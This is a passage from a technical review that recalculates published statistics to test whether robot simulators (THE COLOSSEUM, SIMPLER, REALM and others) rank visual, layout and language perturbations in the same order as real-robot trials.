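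THE COLOSSEUM gives real-world changes for two factors. New colours for the handled object lowered success by 82.6%, and new sizes raised it by 4.34%. These must be relative changes, since they match 19/23 and 1/23, and no two success rates out of 120 differ by either amount. For example, 46 successes in 120 on the unperturbed twin would fall to 8 with the new colours and rise to 48 with the new sizes. The gain from new sizes is therefore almost certainly noise, but the loss from new colours is far too large to be.

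The experimenters saw that colour was so harmful because the policy often misjudged how a recoloured object was positioned and failed to grasp it. The coloured spotlight could also change an object's apparent colour, so the lighting test was partly another test of object colour. A lamp that only dimmed might have done much less harm.

### What the 0.614 measures

Each R² in the table above is calculated within a single factor, so it doesn't compare one factor with another. Pumacay and colleagues took the success rate from each run of each task as one data point, with the simulated result on one axis and the real result on the other. A high value means that the tasks that were easier in simulation under that factor were also easier on the real robot.

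PerAct's simulated results on the same four tasks show how little such a number has to do with harm. They come from the version trained on all 20 tasks, with 25 rollouts per entry:

| Task | Unperturbed | New object colour | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring on peg | 4% | 0% | 8% |
| Slide block | 24% | 4% | 12% |
| Chess piece | 44% | 28% | 48% |
| Scoop cube | 76% | 32% | 60% |
| Average | 37% | 16% | 32% |

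Changing object colour lowered the policy's score by 21 points on average, and adding distractors lowered it by 5. Yet the R² between the two columns of results is 0.99, higher than any value the paper reports between simulation and reality. Both columns follow task difficulty, with the peg lowest and the spatula highest. A simulator could therefore make a factor look four times as harmful as it is on the real robot and still produce a nearly perfect R².

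Each R² value is also based on few tasks. Repeating a task three times adds little information about whether the settings agree on task difficulty. The caption of the paper's scatter chart describes only one run per task, which would leave four points. With four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers, R² is 0.74 or higher about one time in seven. In the simulated benchmark, the texture and size of the receiving object apply to only two of the four tasks. If the comparison used the same two, the high R² for these factors shows little more than a stable difference between the peg task and the spatula task.

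The paper reports no R² for four factors: the texture and size of the handled object, friction, and mass. The friction and mass perturbations have no physical counterpart, so the claim of strong correlation for "at least 7 out of 14" factors means 7 of the 12 that the experimenters could compare. The first version of the paper has "7 out of 12", with the same real-world results.

The missing R² values for texture and size were probably low. Even if all ten reported values were at the bottom of their ranges, they would average (3 × 0.46 + 7 × 0.74)/10 = 0.66, which is above the published average of 0.614. If that average covers the 12 factors with physical versions, the two missing values average about 0.40 at most. A factor can therefore score well on one measure of agreement and badly on the other. Object texture is one of the five factors with a gap under 5% but probably has a low R², and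 table texture has a small gap but an R² of about 0.5.

### How much of a ranking can be recovered

The appendix has enough data for a full ranking of the factors only in simulation, and for the version of PerAct trained on 20 tasks. The eight factors below have simulated results for all four replicated tasks. The RMSD does not distinguish gains from losses.

| Factor | Average success | Average drop (points) | RMSD (points) |
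|---|---|---|---|
| Object colour | 16% | 21 | 26 |
| Table texture | 19% | 18 | 37 |
| Table colour | 23% | 14 | 33 |
| Camera pose | 29% | 8 | 18 |
| Lighting | 30% | 7 | 21 |
| Distractors | 32% | 5 | 10 |
| Object size | 35% | 2 | 31 |
| Background texture | 44% | −7 | 13 |

The paper gives real-robot numbers for only two factors, object colour and object size. Changing the colour hurt performance a lot, while changing the size did not hurt it on average, which is the same order as in simulation. But this is only one of 28 pairs of factors, and a random ordering would match it half the time, so the paper's numbers can't show whether simulated and real robots agree on the full order.

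The average for object size also hides two large effects that cancel out. In simulation, new sizes raised success at sliding the block from 24% to 68% and lowered success at placing the chess piece from 44% to 0%. Size is therefore the second mildest factor by average drop but the third strongest by RMSD. The 4.34% gain on the real robot could hide similar cancellation, so it isn't evidence that object size is safe to ignore.

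Distractors and lighting are two of the three most harmful factors in the paper's overall results, but they are in the lower half of this table. The simulator is the same and only the policies and tasks differ, so anyone checking a simulated ranking on hardware should first recalculate it for the policy and tasks in the hardware test.

### Several changes at once

Pumacay and colleagues also tested combinations of factors on the block-sliding task. They compared staged combinations with three scenes that were more natural (a workbench, a dining table and a study table) and contained the same kinds of change. The main text reports R² values of 0.75 for distractors with a new object size, and 0.83 for those two plus new lighting and table texture. The appendix also reports a value of 0.01 for distractors with new lighting.

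According to the appendix, both the staged and the natural scenes were physical, and the policy was the one trained on real demonstrations. If so, this experiment tests whether staged changes do as much harm as natural ones, and doesn't compare simulation with reality.

A more serious problem is that every correlation behind the published R² values is negative. The appendix lists the success rate in each of five trials of ten rollouts, and recalculating from those numbers reproduces the R² values exactly.

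| Changes | Staged scenes, average | Natural scene, average | Published R² | Recalculated r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractors, object size | 24% | 12% | 0.75 | −0.87 |
| Distractors, lighting | 64% | 46% | 0.01 | −0.10 |
| Distractors, object size, lighting, table texture | 36% | 20% | 0.83 | −0.91 |

In the two combinations that the paper presents as strongly correlated, the correlation is negative, with higher success in the staged scene paired with lower success in the natural one. A positive correlation would also have meant little, because nothing links the first trial in one scene to the first trial in the other. Listing the trials in a different order would change the R² without changing any result.

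The averages are more informative. The three combinations ranked in the same order in staged and natural scenes, although with only three, the orders would match by chance one time in six. The natural scenes were 12 to 18 points harder for each combination. They probably contained other differences that the staged scenes lacked, so staged tests would somewhat overestimate a policy's absolute success.

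### A successor that compares the factors directly

*Colosseum V2* (2026) calculates the kind of correlation that the original paper lacked. It has 28 simulated tasks, three of which the team also tested on a real robot: raising a cube, rotating an arrow and standing a peg upright. The policy is ACT, a small network trained from scratch on 60 real demonstrations per task. The team tested it in the unchanged scene and with new object sizes, object colours, background colours, light colours and distractors. For each task, they correlated simulated and real success rates across these conditions.

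The average Spearman correlation over the three tasks was 0.916, and the average R² was 0.798. The simulator didn't predict absolute success rates well, but within each task its results were roughly linear in the real ones. The team argues that two hardware measurements, one without perturbation and one with, would be enough to determine that line and estimate the effect of the other factors.

One of the six conditions compared is the unchanged scene, which is usually the easiest both in simulation and on the real robot. If it always ranked first, with no ties, the average Spearman correlation over the five factors alone would be about 0.85. That is still much better evidence than the 0.614 that the factors rank in a similar order in both settings. However, the hardware test left out camera pose, table texture and random starting positions for the objects, and in simulation random starting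 positions lowered ACT's success by 21.8% on single-arm tasks.

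## SIMPLER: the same policies in simulation and on the robot

Li and colleagues built SIMPLER to run policies trained on real recordings in a simulator, which neither Factor World nor THE COLOSSEUM did. They compared simulated and real drops in success across factors within a single policy, and they report that the simulator accurately reproduces each policy's sensitivity. Their results support this for the camera, the most harmful factor. For the milder factors, the agreement depends on which policy the real results belong to and on how one counts changes that raised success.

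### A photograph behind simulated objects

SIMPLER doesn't model the whole room. Li and colleagues take the first frame of a video of a real test and erase the robot and the movable objects with an image-editing tool. The simulator draws only the robot and the objects it handles, and the software pastes them over the cleaned photograph:

I′ = M ⊙ I_sim + (1 − M) ⊙ I_real.

Here I_sim is the rendered image, I_real is the photograph, and the mask M is 1 for pixels that show the robot or an object and 0 for all others. For objects whose simulated surface looks clearly wrong, SIMPLER cuts the object out of a real image, aligns the simulated model with it, and projects the real colours onto the model. It recolours the robot arm from real video. Because the arm's apparent colour changes as it moves, SIMPLER tests each policy with four versions of the arm and averages the results.

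The simulated arm also has to respond to commands as the real one does. Li and colleagues replay recorded commands in the simulator and compare the gripper's path with the recorded path. Over T time steps, the error is

L = (1/T) · Σ ‖xₜ − x′ₜ‖ + (1/T) · Σ arcsin( ‖Rₜ − R′ₜ‖ / 2√2 ),

where x and R are the gripper's real position and orientation and x′ and R′ are the simulated ones. The first term is the average distance between the two paths, and the second is half the average angle between the two orientations. They then search for the joint stiffness and damping that make L smallest.

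In these photo-matched scenes, six policies' success rates in simulation correlated with their success rates on Google's robot, with Pearson coefficients of 0.86 to 0.98 on four tasks. The largest ranking mistake on the moving task involved Octo-Base, an open-source policy. It scored slightly below a barely trained RT-1 in simulation but 33 points above it on the robot.

### Two RT-1 policies and five factors

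For the factor test, Li and colleagues replaced the pasted photographs with fully rendered rooms, because a photograph can't show the room from a new camera angle. The factor results therefore come from a plainer simulator than the one behind their main policy correlations. This may not matter much for the two tasks they chose. When they ranked policies in the rendered rooms, the Pearson correlations on these tasks were 0.96 and 0.89, about the same as with the photographs.

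The tasks were picking up a Coke can (75 rollouts per scene) and moving one object next to another (60 per scene). The two policies were versions of RT-1, one trained with image augmentation and one without. Each factor had two new values, except distractors, which had only one in the moving task. Li and colleagues took the performance drops on the real robot from earlier results by Xie and colleagues, whose robot had performed six picking tasks.

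The simulated changes only roughly matched the real ones. The lighting tests used a darker and a brighter room in SIMPLER, but coloured lamps in the real setup. For camera pose, the simulated head pointed lower or higher than usual, while Xie and colleagues turned the real head by an unstated angle. The match was worst for distractors in the moving task. That task's normal scene already contained a distractor, so Li and colleagues removed it in simulation, whereas Xie and colleagues had swapped in new ones on the robot.

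The published drops, averaged over the two simulated tasks, are below in percentage points.

| Factor | Without augmentation: simulated | Without augmentation: real | With augmentation: simulated | With augmentation: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 4.8 | 2.8 | 12.3 | 16.7 |
| Lighting | 5.7 | 8.3 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Distractors | 8.0 | 11.1 | 5.9 | 8.3 |
| Table texture | 14.4 | 38.9 | 18.9 | 16.7 |
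| Camera pose | 47.3 | 45.8 | 39.4 | 37.5 |

For the policy without augmentation, the five factors are in the same order in both columns, so the Spearman correlation is 1. A random order would match with probability 1/120.

For the policy with augmentation, background and table texture tie on the robot, so each gets the average of ranks 3 and 4. From the top of the table to the bottom, the simulated ranks are 3, 2, 1, 4, 5 and the real ranks are 3.5, 1, 2, 3.5, 5. The average rank is 3 in both lists. Subtracting it gives 0, −1, −2, 1, 2 and 0.5, −2, −1, 0.5, 2. The products of these pairs add up to 8.5, and the squares add up to 10 and 9.5, so

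ρ = 8.5 / √(10 × 9.5) = 0.87.

Lighting and distractors are the only pair in the wrong order, and they are just 4 points apart on the robot.

Taken at face value, this is much better than Factor World's 0.5 to 0.7. That comparison used the same real drops listed here under "without augmentation", so the improvement would have to come from the simulation.

### The right order with the wrong sizes

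Even with a Spearman correlation of 1, the drops can differ in size. New table textures reduced the performance of the policy without augmentation by 38.9 points on the robot and 14.4 in simulation. On the robot, that drop was 85% as large as the one from moving the camera, compared with 30% in simulation. A team relying on the simulator would have known to fix the camera first and the table second, but it would have badly underestimated how much the new textures hurt the policy on the robot.

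The MMRV is zero for this policy, so it also doesn't reflect the error. Pearson's r does, because it is lower for this policy (0.83) than for the policy with augmentation (0.97), even though simulation puts the factors in perfect order only for this policy.

The error also limits a shortcut that Colosseum V2 proposes, which is to convert all the simulated results using two real tests, one with a perturbation and one without. If the perturbed test changes the camera, the conversion factor is 45.8/47.3, and the predicted loss from new table textures is 14 points, far below the real loss of 39. If it changes the table texture, the factor is 38.9/14.4, and the predicted loss from the camera change is 128 points, which is impossible.

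The camera drops are almost identical in simulation (47.3 points) and on the robot (45.8), but the simulated figure averages a 75-point drop on the can task and a 19-point drop on the moving task. All the real tasks were picking tasks, so the can task is the closer comparison, and there the simulator overstated the harm by about 30 points. The simulated and real rankings of the perturbations agree more closely than the sizes of the drops. On the can task alone, the Spearman correlations are 0.90 without augmentation and 0.95 with it, and on the moving task alone they are 0.90 and 0.62.

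The direction of the camera change also mattered. In the moving task, the policy without augmentation lost 35 points when the camera pointed lower and only 3 when it pointed higher. If the experimenters had tested only the higher view, the camera would have been the least harmful of the five factors on that task.

### Which policy do the real drops belong to?

For the policy trained without augmentation, Li and colleagues list exactly the same real-robot drops that Xie and colleagues report for the policy trained with both random crops and random colour changes.

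One possible explanation is that the two real columns are swapped. The simulated drops for each policy would then belong next to the other policy's real drops, and the agreement would be much weaker:

| | As published | Real columns swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman, policy without augmentation | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Spearman, policy with augmentation | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Pearson, policy without augmentation | 0.83 | 0.92 |
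| Pearson, policy with augmentation | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| MMRV, policy without augmentation | 0.000 | 0.067 |
| MMRV, policy with augmentation | 0.016 | 0.044 |

With five factors, a random order reaches a rank correlation of 0.6 or higher about one time in six. The Pearson correlations would not have revealed a swap, because the camera dominates them and they average about 0.9 with or without one.

The published agreement would still hold under two other explanations. First, the labels could be swapped on both the simulated and the real results, so that the columns are paired correctly and only the names are wrong. The simulated baselines are slight evidence for this. In the normal rendered room, the policy labelled "without augmentation" succeeded in 92% of can rollouts and 47% of moving rollouts, compared with 80% and 38% for the other policy. One would expect the policy with augmentation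 to do better there, because rendered images are unfamiliar to a policy trained on real ones.

Alternatively, the description in the 2023 paper could be wrong. Xie and colleagues found that random crops helped most with new camera positions and table textures, and under SIMPLER's labels the augmented policy loses less to both. If the 2023 description is right, the augmented policy loses more. That could still fit their finding if the policy without augmentation started lower and so had less to lose. To do worse on new tables than the augmented policy's 52.8% after dropping only 16.7 points, it would have to start below 70%. Xie and colleagues show the success rates of the policy without augmentation only as bars, without printed values.

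The better agreement under the published labels can't show that those labels are right, because that argument assumes the simulator predicts the order of factors, which is what the test was meant to check.

Ted Xiao and Chelsea Finn co-wrote both papers, so the SIMPLER team may have had information that neither paper contains. The abstract of Li and colleagues' later conference version and their project page both repeat the claim about sensitivity, and neither mentions a correction. The mismatch between the two papers doesn't establish which of them is wrong.

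It also affects Li and colleagues' claim that SIMPLER captures the effect of training with augmentation. With the columns as labelled, augmentation reduced the real loss from new table textures by 22 points, its largest effect on any factor, but increased the simulated loss by 4.5 points. The direction of the effect in simulation matches the direction on the real robot for background, distractors and camera, but not for lighting or table texture. If only the real columns are swapped, the direction matches only for lighting and table texture.

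### Gains counted as losses

The simulated column also departs from the paper's formula for a factor's effect, and this matters for the label question. The formula averages the signed changes in success, so gains and losses cancel. The table of results instead averages the sizes of the changes, and the accompanying chart shows every simulated change as a loss.

Success was higher in 16 of the 38 changed scenes than in the unchanged one. Under both new lighting conditions, the policy without augmentation picked up the can in 96% of rollouts, up from 92%, and the table records this gain as an effect of 4 points. In the moving task, both policies did better with every new background and lighting level, which suggests that the normal room was a difficult setting. The real drops of 2.8 to 45.8 points are ordinary differences between averages, so the two sides of the comparison use different measures.

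The simulated drops below are calculated from the published success rates and keep their signs, so negative numbers are gains. One published rate, 0.901, is impossible with 75 rollouts, so the calculation uses 0.907, the nearest possible value.

| Factor | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | −5.8 | −4.2 |
| Distractors | −5.3 | −3.2 |
| Background | −4.2 | 3.1 |
| Table texture | 10.3 | 15.6 |
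| Camera pose | 47.3 | 39.4 |

The simulated order of the perturbations is now the same for both policies, so the two Spearman correlations with the real results are 0.70 and 0.97 regardless of which real column belongs to which policy.

The moving task tested distractors by removing them. Success rose by 13 points without augmentation and 8 points with it, and it seems fair to count these gains as harm done by the distractors. Counting them this way moves distractors above background in the ranking for both policies. The simulated orders are again identical, and the correlations become 0.90 and 0.82.

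| How the simulated changes are counted | Spearman, as published | Spearman, real columns swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Size only, as in the paper | 1.00 and 0.87 | 0.56 and 0.60 |
| With signs | 0.70 and 0.97 | 0.97 and 0.70 |
| With signs, removed distractors counted as harm | 0.90 and 0.82 | 0.82 and 0.90 |

The two rows with signs are better evidence than the first, because they measure harm the same way as the real column and don't depend on the disputed labels. They suggest agreement between 0.70 and 0.97, which is good for five factors but not perfect.

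The low end of that range comes entirely from the order of background, lighting and distractors, which have similar effects in simulation. Even in the published table, lighting and background differ by only 0.9 points for the policy without augmentation. Different outcomes in three of the 270 simulated rollouts behind either figure could have reversed their order. In simulation, camera pose comes first and table texture second for both policies, however one counts. On the robot, camera pose also comes first in both columns, and table texture is second in one and tied for second in the other.

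### The MMRV values

The published MMRV values have a discrepancy of their own. For the policy with augmentation, lighting and distractors are in the wrong order and lie 4.1 points apart on the robot. Each therefore has a largest violation of 0.041, and the other three factors have none. The formula averages over all five factors:

(0.041 + 0.041 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.016.

Li and colleagues report an MMRV of 0.016 in their chart but 0.041 in their table. All four non-zero MMRV values in the table equal the largest single violation instead of the average. The gap is widest for the moving task with augmentation, where the table gives 0.125 and the formula gives 0.058. The zero for the can task without augmentation is also doubtful, because lighting and distractors are again in the wrong order and the formula gives 0.011.

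The problem seems to be confined to the factor results. For instance, the MMRV of 0.031 for ranking six policies on the can task matches the formula. The problem barely affects the paper's argument, because most of the misprinted values make the simulator look worse than it was. But anyone who compares a new simulator's MMRV with the published 0.041 will be comparing an average with a maximum, which will make the new simulator look better than it should.

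### Solid and patterned tables

Li and colleagues also split table texture into two kinds. On the robot, new solid colours lowered success by 4% on average over the two policies, and new patterns lowered it by 25%. In simulation the drops were 2% and 24%, one of the closest matches in the paper. The split also shows how much a factor's rank depends on the examples chosen for it. Table texture would have been one of the mildest factors if only solid colours had been tested, and clearly second to the camera if only patterns had been.

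The simulated pair roughly checks out. The published success rates give drops of 1 and 25 points if one keeps the signs. (Without the signs, solid colours would have an effect of 8 points, so the team seems to have calculated these figures differently from the main table.)

The real-robot drops of 4% and 25% are harder to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Any weighted average of those figures is at most 25%, but the two policies' real drops for table texture are 38.9 and 16.7 points, which average 27.8. Xie and colleagues also describe their new table textures as patterned paper and mention no solid colours. The 4% and 25% may therefore come from other rollouts or a different calculation, so they are weaker evidence than they first appear.

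### A robot arm in gift paper

The comparisons so far used existing real results, but in one case Li and colleagues made a prediction in simulation and then tested it on the robot. While tuning the simulated arm's colours, they noticed that Octo-Base was very sensitive to colour changes. It never picked up the can with the untuned arm, but succeeded in 29.3% of rollouts with one of the tuned arms. RT-1-X, a version of RT-1 trained on the same collection of robot data as Octo-Base, was much less sensitive. The researchers then wrapped the real arm in several kinds of gift paper and repeated the can task.

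| Policy | Simulated, across arm colours | Real, normal arm | Real, wrapped arm | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1-X | 50.7–65.3% | 76.0% | 52.0% | 24.0 points | 32% |
| Octo-Base | 0–29.3% | 29.3% | 0% | 29.3 points | 100% |

Li and colleagues conclude that Octo-Base is more sensitive than RT-1-X, as the simulator predicted. Octo-Base's success rate fell to zero, while RT-1-X's fell by less than a third, but in absolute terms the two drops differ by only 5 percentage points. If each real success rate comes from 75 rollouts, the usual number for this task, that difference has a standard error of about 9 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

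Comparing absolute drops is also an unfair test of the prediction, because Octo-Base started at 29.3% and could not drop by more than 29.3 points. The relative drop is probably the better measure. The test changed little for someone choosing between the two policies, though, because RT-1-X was 47 points ahead with the normal arm and 52 with the wrapped one.

A prediction made before the hardware test deserves more weight than a correlation calculated afterwards. But this one only ranked two policies under one factor, and a random guess would have picked the more sensitive policy half the time. Li and colleagues didn't test either policy on the robot under the other five factors, so we can't tell from their results whether a new arm texture is worse than, say, a new camera pose.

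This method also can't rank the factors for Octo-Base. In the rendered rooms used for the factor test, it picked up the can in 0.6% of rollouts and completed the moving task in 3.1%, compared with 29.3% and 35.0% on the robot. Because its success rates in simulation were already so low, no factor could have reduced them much, and every factor would have looked harmless.

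## REALM: five perturbations checked on a Franka arm

Sedlacek and colleagues released REALM in December 2025. Like SIMPLER's factor test, it renders the whole scene, but it runs newer policies. On a poster two months earlier, they described the aim as answering "how does my policy perform on task X if Y is changed" without hours of robot time. In their hardware tests, simulated and real scores were close. But the published analysis compares policies and tasks, and doesn't test whether the perturbations rank in the same order in simulation and on the real robot.

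REALM simulates the hardware used to collect DROID, a large open dataset of robot recordings. This setup, which many laboratories use, has a seven-jointed Franka arm, external cameras and a wrist camera. The benchmark runs in Isaac Sim, Nvidia's robot simulator, and has 15 perturbations. Each changes what the cameras see, the wording of the instruction or how the arm has to move, and several change more than one of these.

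### A controller fitted to three recordings

If the simulated arm responds differently to the same command, a policy can fail in simulation for reasons that have nothing to do with the scene. Sedlacek and colleagues therefore rebuilt DROID's controller in the simulator and fitted 14 numbers, two for each joint. One is friction, and the other is armature, which represents the inertia of the joint's motor. They replayed real recordings in simulation and looked for the values that minimised

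L = Σᵢ Σₜ ‖q_real(i,t) − q_sim(i,t)‖²,

where q(i,t) is the list of seven joint angles at time t of recording i. Replaying was slow, so they used only three recordings. An evolutionary algorithm, which keeps varying the best values found so far, gave a first estimate, and a further search refined it.

SIMPLER's error measured the path of the gripper and REALM's measures every joint, but neither measures what happens when the gripper touches something. Object mass is one of REALM's 15 factors, and a good fit is weak evidence that a heavier object that slips on the robot will also slip in simulation.

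### Nearly 800 pairs of rollouts

For the hardware check, the team used a scene in their own laboratory that was new to the policies, and built a "digital cousin" of it, a simulated scene that resembles the real one without copying it exactly. They ran the same three VLAs in both scenes: π0, π0-FAST and GR00T N1.5. Others had already fine-tuned the two π policies on DROID data, and the team fine-tuned GR00T themselves.

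The test covered seven tasks and five perturbations, which the paper's text describes only as visual and behavioural. It produced nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated rollouts, scored by task progression. If the pairs were spread evenly, each combination of policy, task and condition would have six to eight, depending on whether the total includes the unperturbed scene.

Sedlacek and colleagues describe the overall Pearson correlation as strong and the MMRV as low. They also report high correlations under each perturbation, all with p < 0.001. That p-value only rules out a correlation of zero, which was unlikely anyway because some tasks are harder than others both in simulation and on the robot. With 21 points (three policies on seven tasks), a correlation of about 0.67 is enough to reach p < 0.001 if the points are treated as independent, although they share policies and tasks.

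Each single-factor correlation compares policies and tasks under one perturbation, so, like THE COLOSSEUM's R² values, it can't be used to rank the factors. The overall chart combines the factors, but it also includes those differences between policies and tasks, so it doesn't isolate the differences between factors. The team used the MMRV to check the ranking of policies, not factors.

The points lie close to the line where simulated and real scores are equal, which is better evidence about factors. How much this helps depends on how far each factor's average lies from that line. In the benchmark's own simulated tests, moving the object lowered task progression by 0.12 for both π policies. If each factor's simulated average were within 0.05 of its real value, that drop would be large enough to rank object position as more harmful than any factor that lowered progression by less than 0.02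 in simulation, but not more harmful than one that lowered it by 0.05.

There are probably enough real rollouts for a direct comparison, with roughly 130 to 160 per factor. If scores within one combination of policy, task and factor have a standard deviation of 0.35, which is plausible for a partial-credit score between 0 and 1, the difference between two factors' averages has a standard error of about 0.04. That is precise enough to distinguish a factor that lowers the average score by 0.12 from one that has no effect, but not to rank several mild factors. Publishing the five real averages beside the five simulated ones would allow this comparison, which the separate correlations do not.

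### Do the policies look at the same places?

Unlike SIMPLER's team, Sedlacek and colleagues judged the simulator's images realistic enough without matching textures to real photographs. To check this, they replayed one robot trajectory in simulation and in the real world, so that differences in control could not affect the result, and compared what π0 attended to in each.

π0 generates movements with a part of the network called the action expert, which starts from random noise and refines it in steps. At each step it gives weights to patches of the camera images, and a map of these weights shows which parts of the scene it draws on most. For two maps a and b, written as lists of weights, the cosine similarity is

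cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √( Σ aᵢ² · Σ bᵢ² ).

The team averaged the similarity between maps from the last refinement step over about 280 frames and all of the action expert's layers and attention heads. The average was 0.85 out of 1.

Attention weights are never negative, so even very different maps can have a similarity well above zero. Suppose an image has four patches, with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the real video and 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in the simulated one. The order is reversed, but the similarity is still 0.20/0.30 = 0.67. The 0.85 would therefore be easier to interpret next to the scores for two real videos of the same movement and for a real video in which the policy fails.

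The average can also hide a short but important difference. If nine frames in ten scored 0.90 and the rest scored 0.40, the average would be 0.85, and the low-scoring frames could be those where the gripper closes. Even a perfect score would only show that π0 attends to the same places, since it could still encode the patches there differently.

Sedlacek and colleagues support the method by citing *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (2025), which used a related measure to decide which factors need more training data. The measure compared a policy's internal representations of the first camera images, without running the policy on hardware. In simulated tasks, this worked at least as well as using measured success rates, a result the paper calls "preliminary evidence".

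That use suggests a more relevant test for REALM, which is to measure how far each perturbation moves π0's attention from its normal pattern in real images and in simulated ones, then compare the two rankings. The published check compares a real video with a simulated one, so it tests the general realism of the images and can't show whether a simulated lamp disturbs the policy as much as a real lamp does.

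### Fifteen factors in simulation

The full benchmark has ten tasks modelled on DROID episodes. Eight involve picking up or placing objects, and two involve opening or closing a drawer. Each policy was run 25 times per task in the normal setting and under each of the 15 perturbations, for a total of about 4,000 rollouts. At *RoboDojo*'s pace of 1.1 minutes per rollout, this would take more than 70 hours per policy on a real robot.

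Sedlacek and colleagues rank the factors by RMSD, normalised for each policy. The most influential factor comes first.

| Place | Change | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An unseen object to handle | Appearance, wording, movement |
| 2 | Position and orientation of the object | Appearance, movement |
| 3 | New distractors | Appearance |
| 4 | Instruction that requires knowledge of the world | Wording |
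| 5 | Instruction that refers to a human need | Wording |
| 6 | Size and shape of the object | Appearance, movement |
| 7 | Another familiar object from the scene | Wording, movement |
| 8 | External camera shifted | Appearance |
| 9 | A different skill with the same object | Wording, movement |
| 10 and 13 | Object described by its properties; similar verbs and no articles | Wording |
| 11 | Mass of the object | Movement |
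| 12 | Instruction that uses spatial relations | Wording |
| 14 | Colour and intensity of the light | Appearance |
| 15 | Blur and contrast | Appearance |

Ten of REALM's 15 factors have no hardware check, including all five that change only the wording. The team has real results for both factors in only ten of the 105 possible pairs. For the unchecked factors, they point out that many of their findings match failures seen in smaller real-world tests by other groups. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* later included language changes when it compared REALM and two other simulators with a real DROID robot.

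Changes of wording are at least easy to match, because the policy can receive exactly the same sentence in simulation and on the real robot. But their places in the table depend heavily on π0, which lost far more than π0-FAST when the wording changed. Sedlacek and colleagues think this accounts for much of the measured effect. Rewording may therefore not matter more to π0-FAST than a change in the object's shape.

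The bottom of the ranking is also less certain than it looks. With a standard deviation of 0.35 between rollouts, the difference between two averages of 25 has a standard error of

0.35 × √(2/25) = 0.10.

A factor with no effect would therefore have an RMSD of about 0.10. Sedlacek and colleagues report at least 0.12 for all four purely visual factors. If lighting or blur is near that minimum, most of its measured effect could be due to chance, and the ranking of lighting relative to blur means very little.

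Lighting's mild effect fits the results from Google's robot, where coloured lamps lowered RT-1's score by only 8 points, but it conflicts with THE COLOSSEUM, where lighting was one of the three most harmful factors overall. Sedlacek and colleagues suggest that DROID's varied visual conditions, together with pretraining on internet images, made their policies robust to lighting changes. Variety in the training data can't be the whole explanation, because DROID also has unusually varied viewpoints, yet camera changes still rank as much more harmful than lighting changes.

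### When a moved camera helps

RMSD ignores the sign of a change, and camera shifts sometimes raised the scores of both π0 and π0-FAST. The camera's eighth place therefore means that viewpoint changes the results a good deal, not that it is the eighth most harmful factor. In a ranking by average drop, the camera could be much lower. Moving the object would probably stay near the top, since it clearly hurt both π policies.

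The gains may occur because the normal setting has a single viewpoint, which may not be a good one. A random shift can bring the object into clearer view, just as some new rooms made SIMPLER's moving task easier. If so, the camera's effect would depend on its starting position, and a physical robot with a better starting viewpoint could do worse after a shift even though the simulated robot does better.

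A developer needs more varied training data if a factor reliably lowers scores, but may only need a better camera position if it raises some scores and lowers others. Petrík (2025), one of REALM's creators, lists "high sensitivity to camera view" as a main lesson in the lecture slides *Vision Language Models in Robotics*. This is accurate if "sensitivity" means change in either direction, but readers could easily take it to mean lower scores.

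REALM also shifts only the external camera, not the wrist camera that mattered so much in *RoboLab*. Its policies kept their normal wrist view, which may have helped them cope with the shifts. RT-1 had no second view when its camera moved on Google's robot. So the fact that camera shifts ranked first in that test and eighth in REALM doesn't show that either result is wrong.

### Weak policies and uninformative perturbations

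Sedlacek and colleagues warn that most perturbations become uninformative when a policy already does badly on the unperturbed task. They tried to limit this by keeping the normal settings close to DROID's training data. Partial credit also helps, because a perturbation can reduce the number of stages a policy completes even if the policy never finishes the task. GR00T still scored so much lower than the other two policies that the team left it out when discussing the policies' individual weaknesses.

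The ranking still includes GR00T, along with π0 and π0-FAST. If the normalisation gives each policy equal weight, GR00T accounts for a third of the ranking, even though the team considers its responses less informative. Dropping GR00T and ranking the factors separately for π0 and π0-FAST would show how much the order depends on it.

Low scores can also make the hardware validation look better. A policy that fails early under every perturbation, both in simulation and on the robot, adds points near the bottom-left corner of every chart. Those points lie close to the line of equal scores and, combined with the higher points from better policies, strengthen the correlation, but they contain almost no information about which perturbation does the most harm.

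## Three simulators checked against one set of real trials

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (June 2026) compares the perturbations with one another, which the hardware check by Sedlacek and colleagues did not do. Its team ran five VLAs in three simulators and on a real arm, under four categories of perturbation. The order of the categories from most to least harmful was the same in REALM as on the real arm, but partly different in VLA-Arena and SIMPLER. For current VLAs, this is the most direct evidence so far that a simulator can rank perturbations correctly. But the categories are broad and differ greatly in difficulty, so getting their order right is easier than it looks.

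### Nine tasks and four categories of change

The real robot was a DROID arm, the hardware that REALM simulates. The team chose nine tabletop tasks, such as moving, rotating, opening and closing objects, and looked for or built a close counterpart of each in the simulators. The policies were π0, π0-FAST, π0.5 and two versions of Nvidia's GR00T (N1.6 and N1.7). *VLA-Arena* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the one simulator not covered in earlier sections, has 170 tasks at three levels of difficulty.

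The four categories were:

- Vision: blur, contrast, and the colour and condition of the light.
- Layout: where the objects are.
- Language: how the instruction is worded.
- Behaviour: an object to handle that the policy has not seen before.

The team ran 20 simulated and 5 real rollouts for each combination of policy, task and category, and reports 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real rollouts in all. Each policy therefore had about 45 real rollouts per category. SIMPLER has no test with unseen objects, and the team left two rotation tasks out of the SIMPLER tests for lack of training data.

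### The order of harm

In the paper's min-max scores, 0 is a policy's least harmful category and 1 its most harmful. These are the averages over the five policies:

| Setting | Vision | Layout | Language | Behaviour | Order, most harmful first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.008 | 0.679 | 0.241 | 1.000 | Behaviour, layout, language, vision |
| REALM | 0.000 | 0.644 | 0.473 | 1.000 | Behaviour, layout, language, vision |
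| VLA-Arena | 0.095 | 1.000 | 0.031 | 0.297 | Layout, behaviour, vision, language |
| SIMPLER | 0.540 | 0.670 | 0.340 | | Layout, vision, language |

REALM's order is identical to the robot's, so its Spearman correlation is 1. A random order of four categories would match one time in 24. In VLA-Arena, layout has changed places with behaviour, and vision with language. Each category is one rank away from its real position, so the squared differences add up to 4 and

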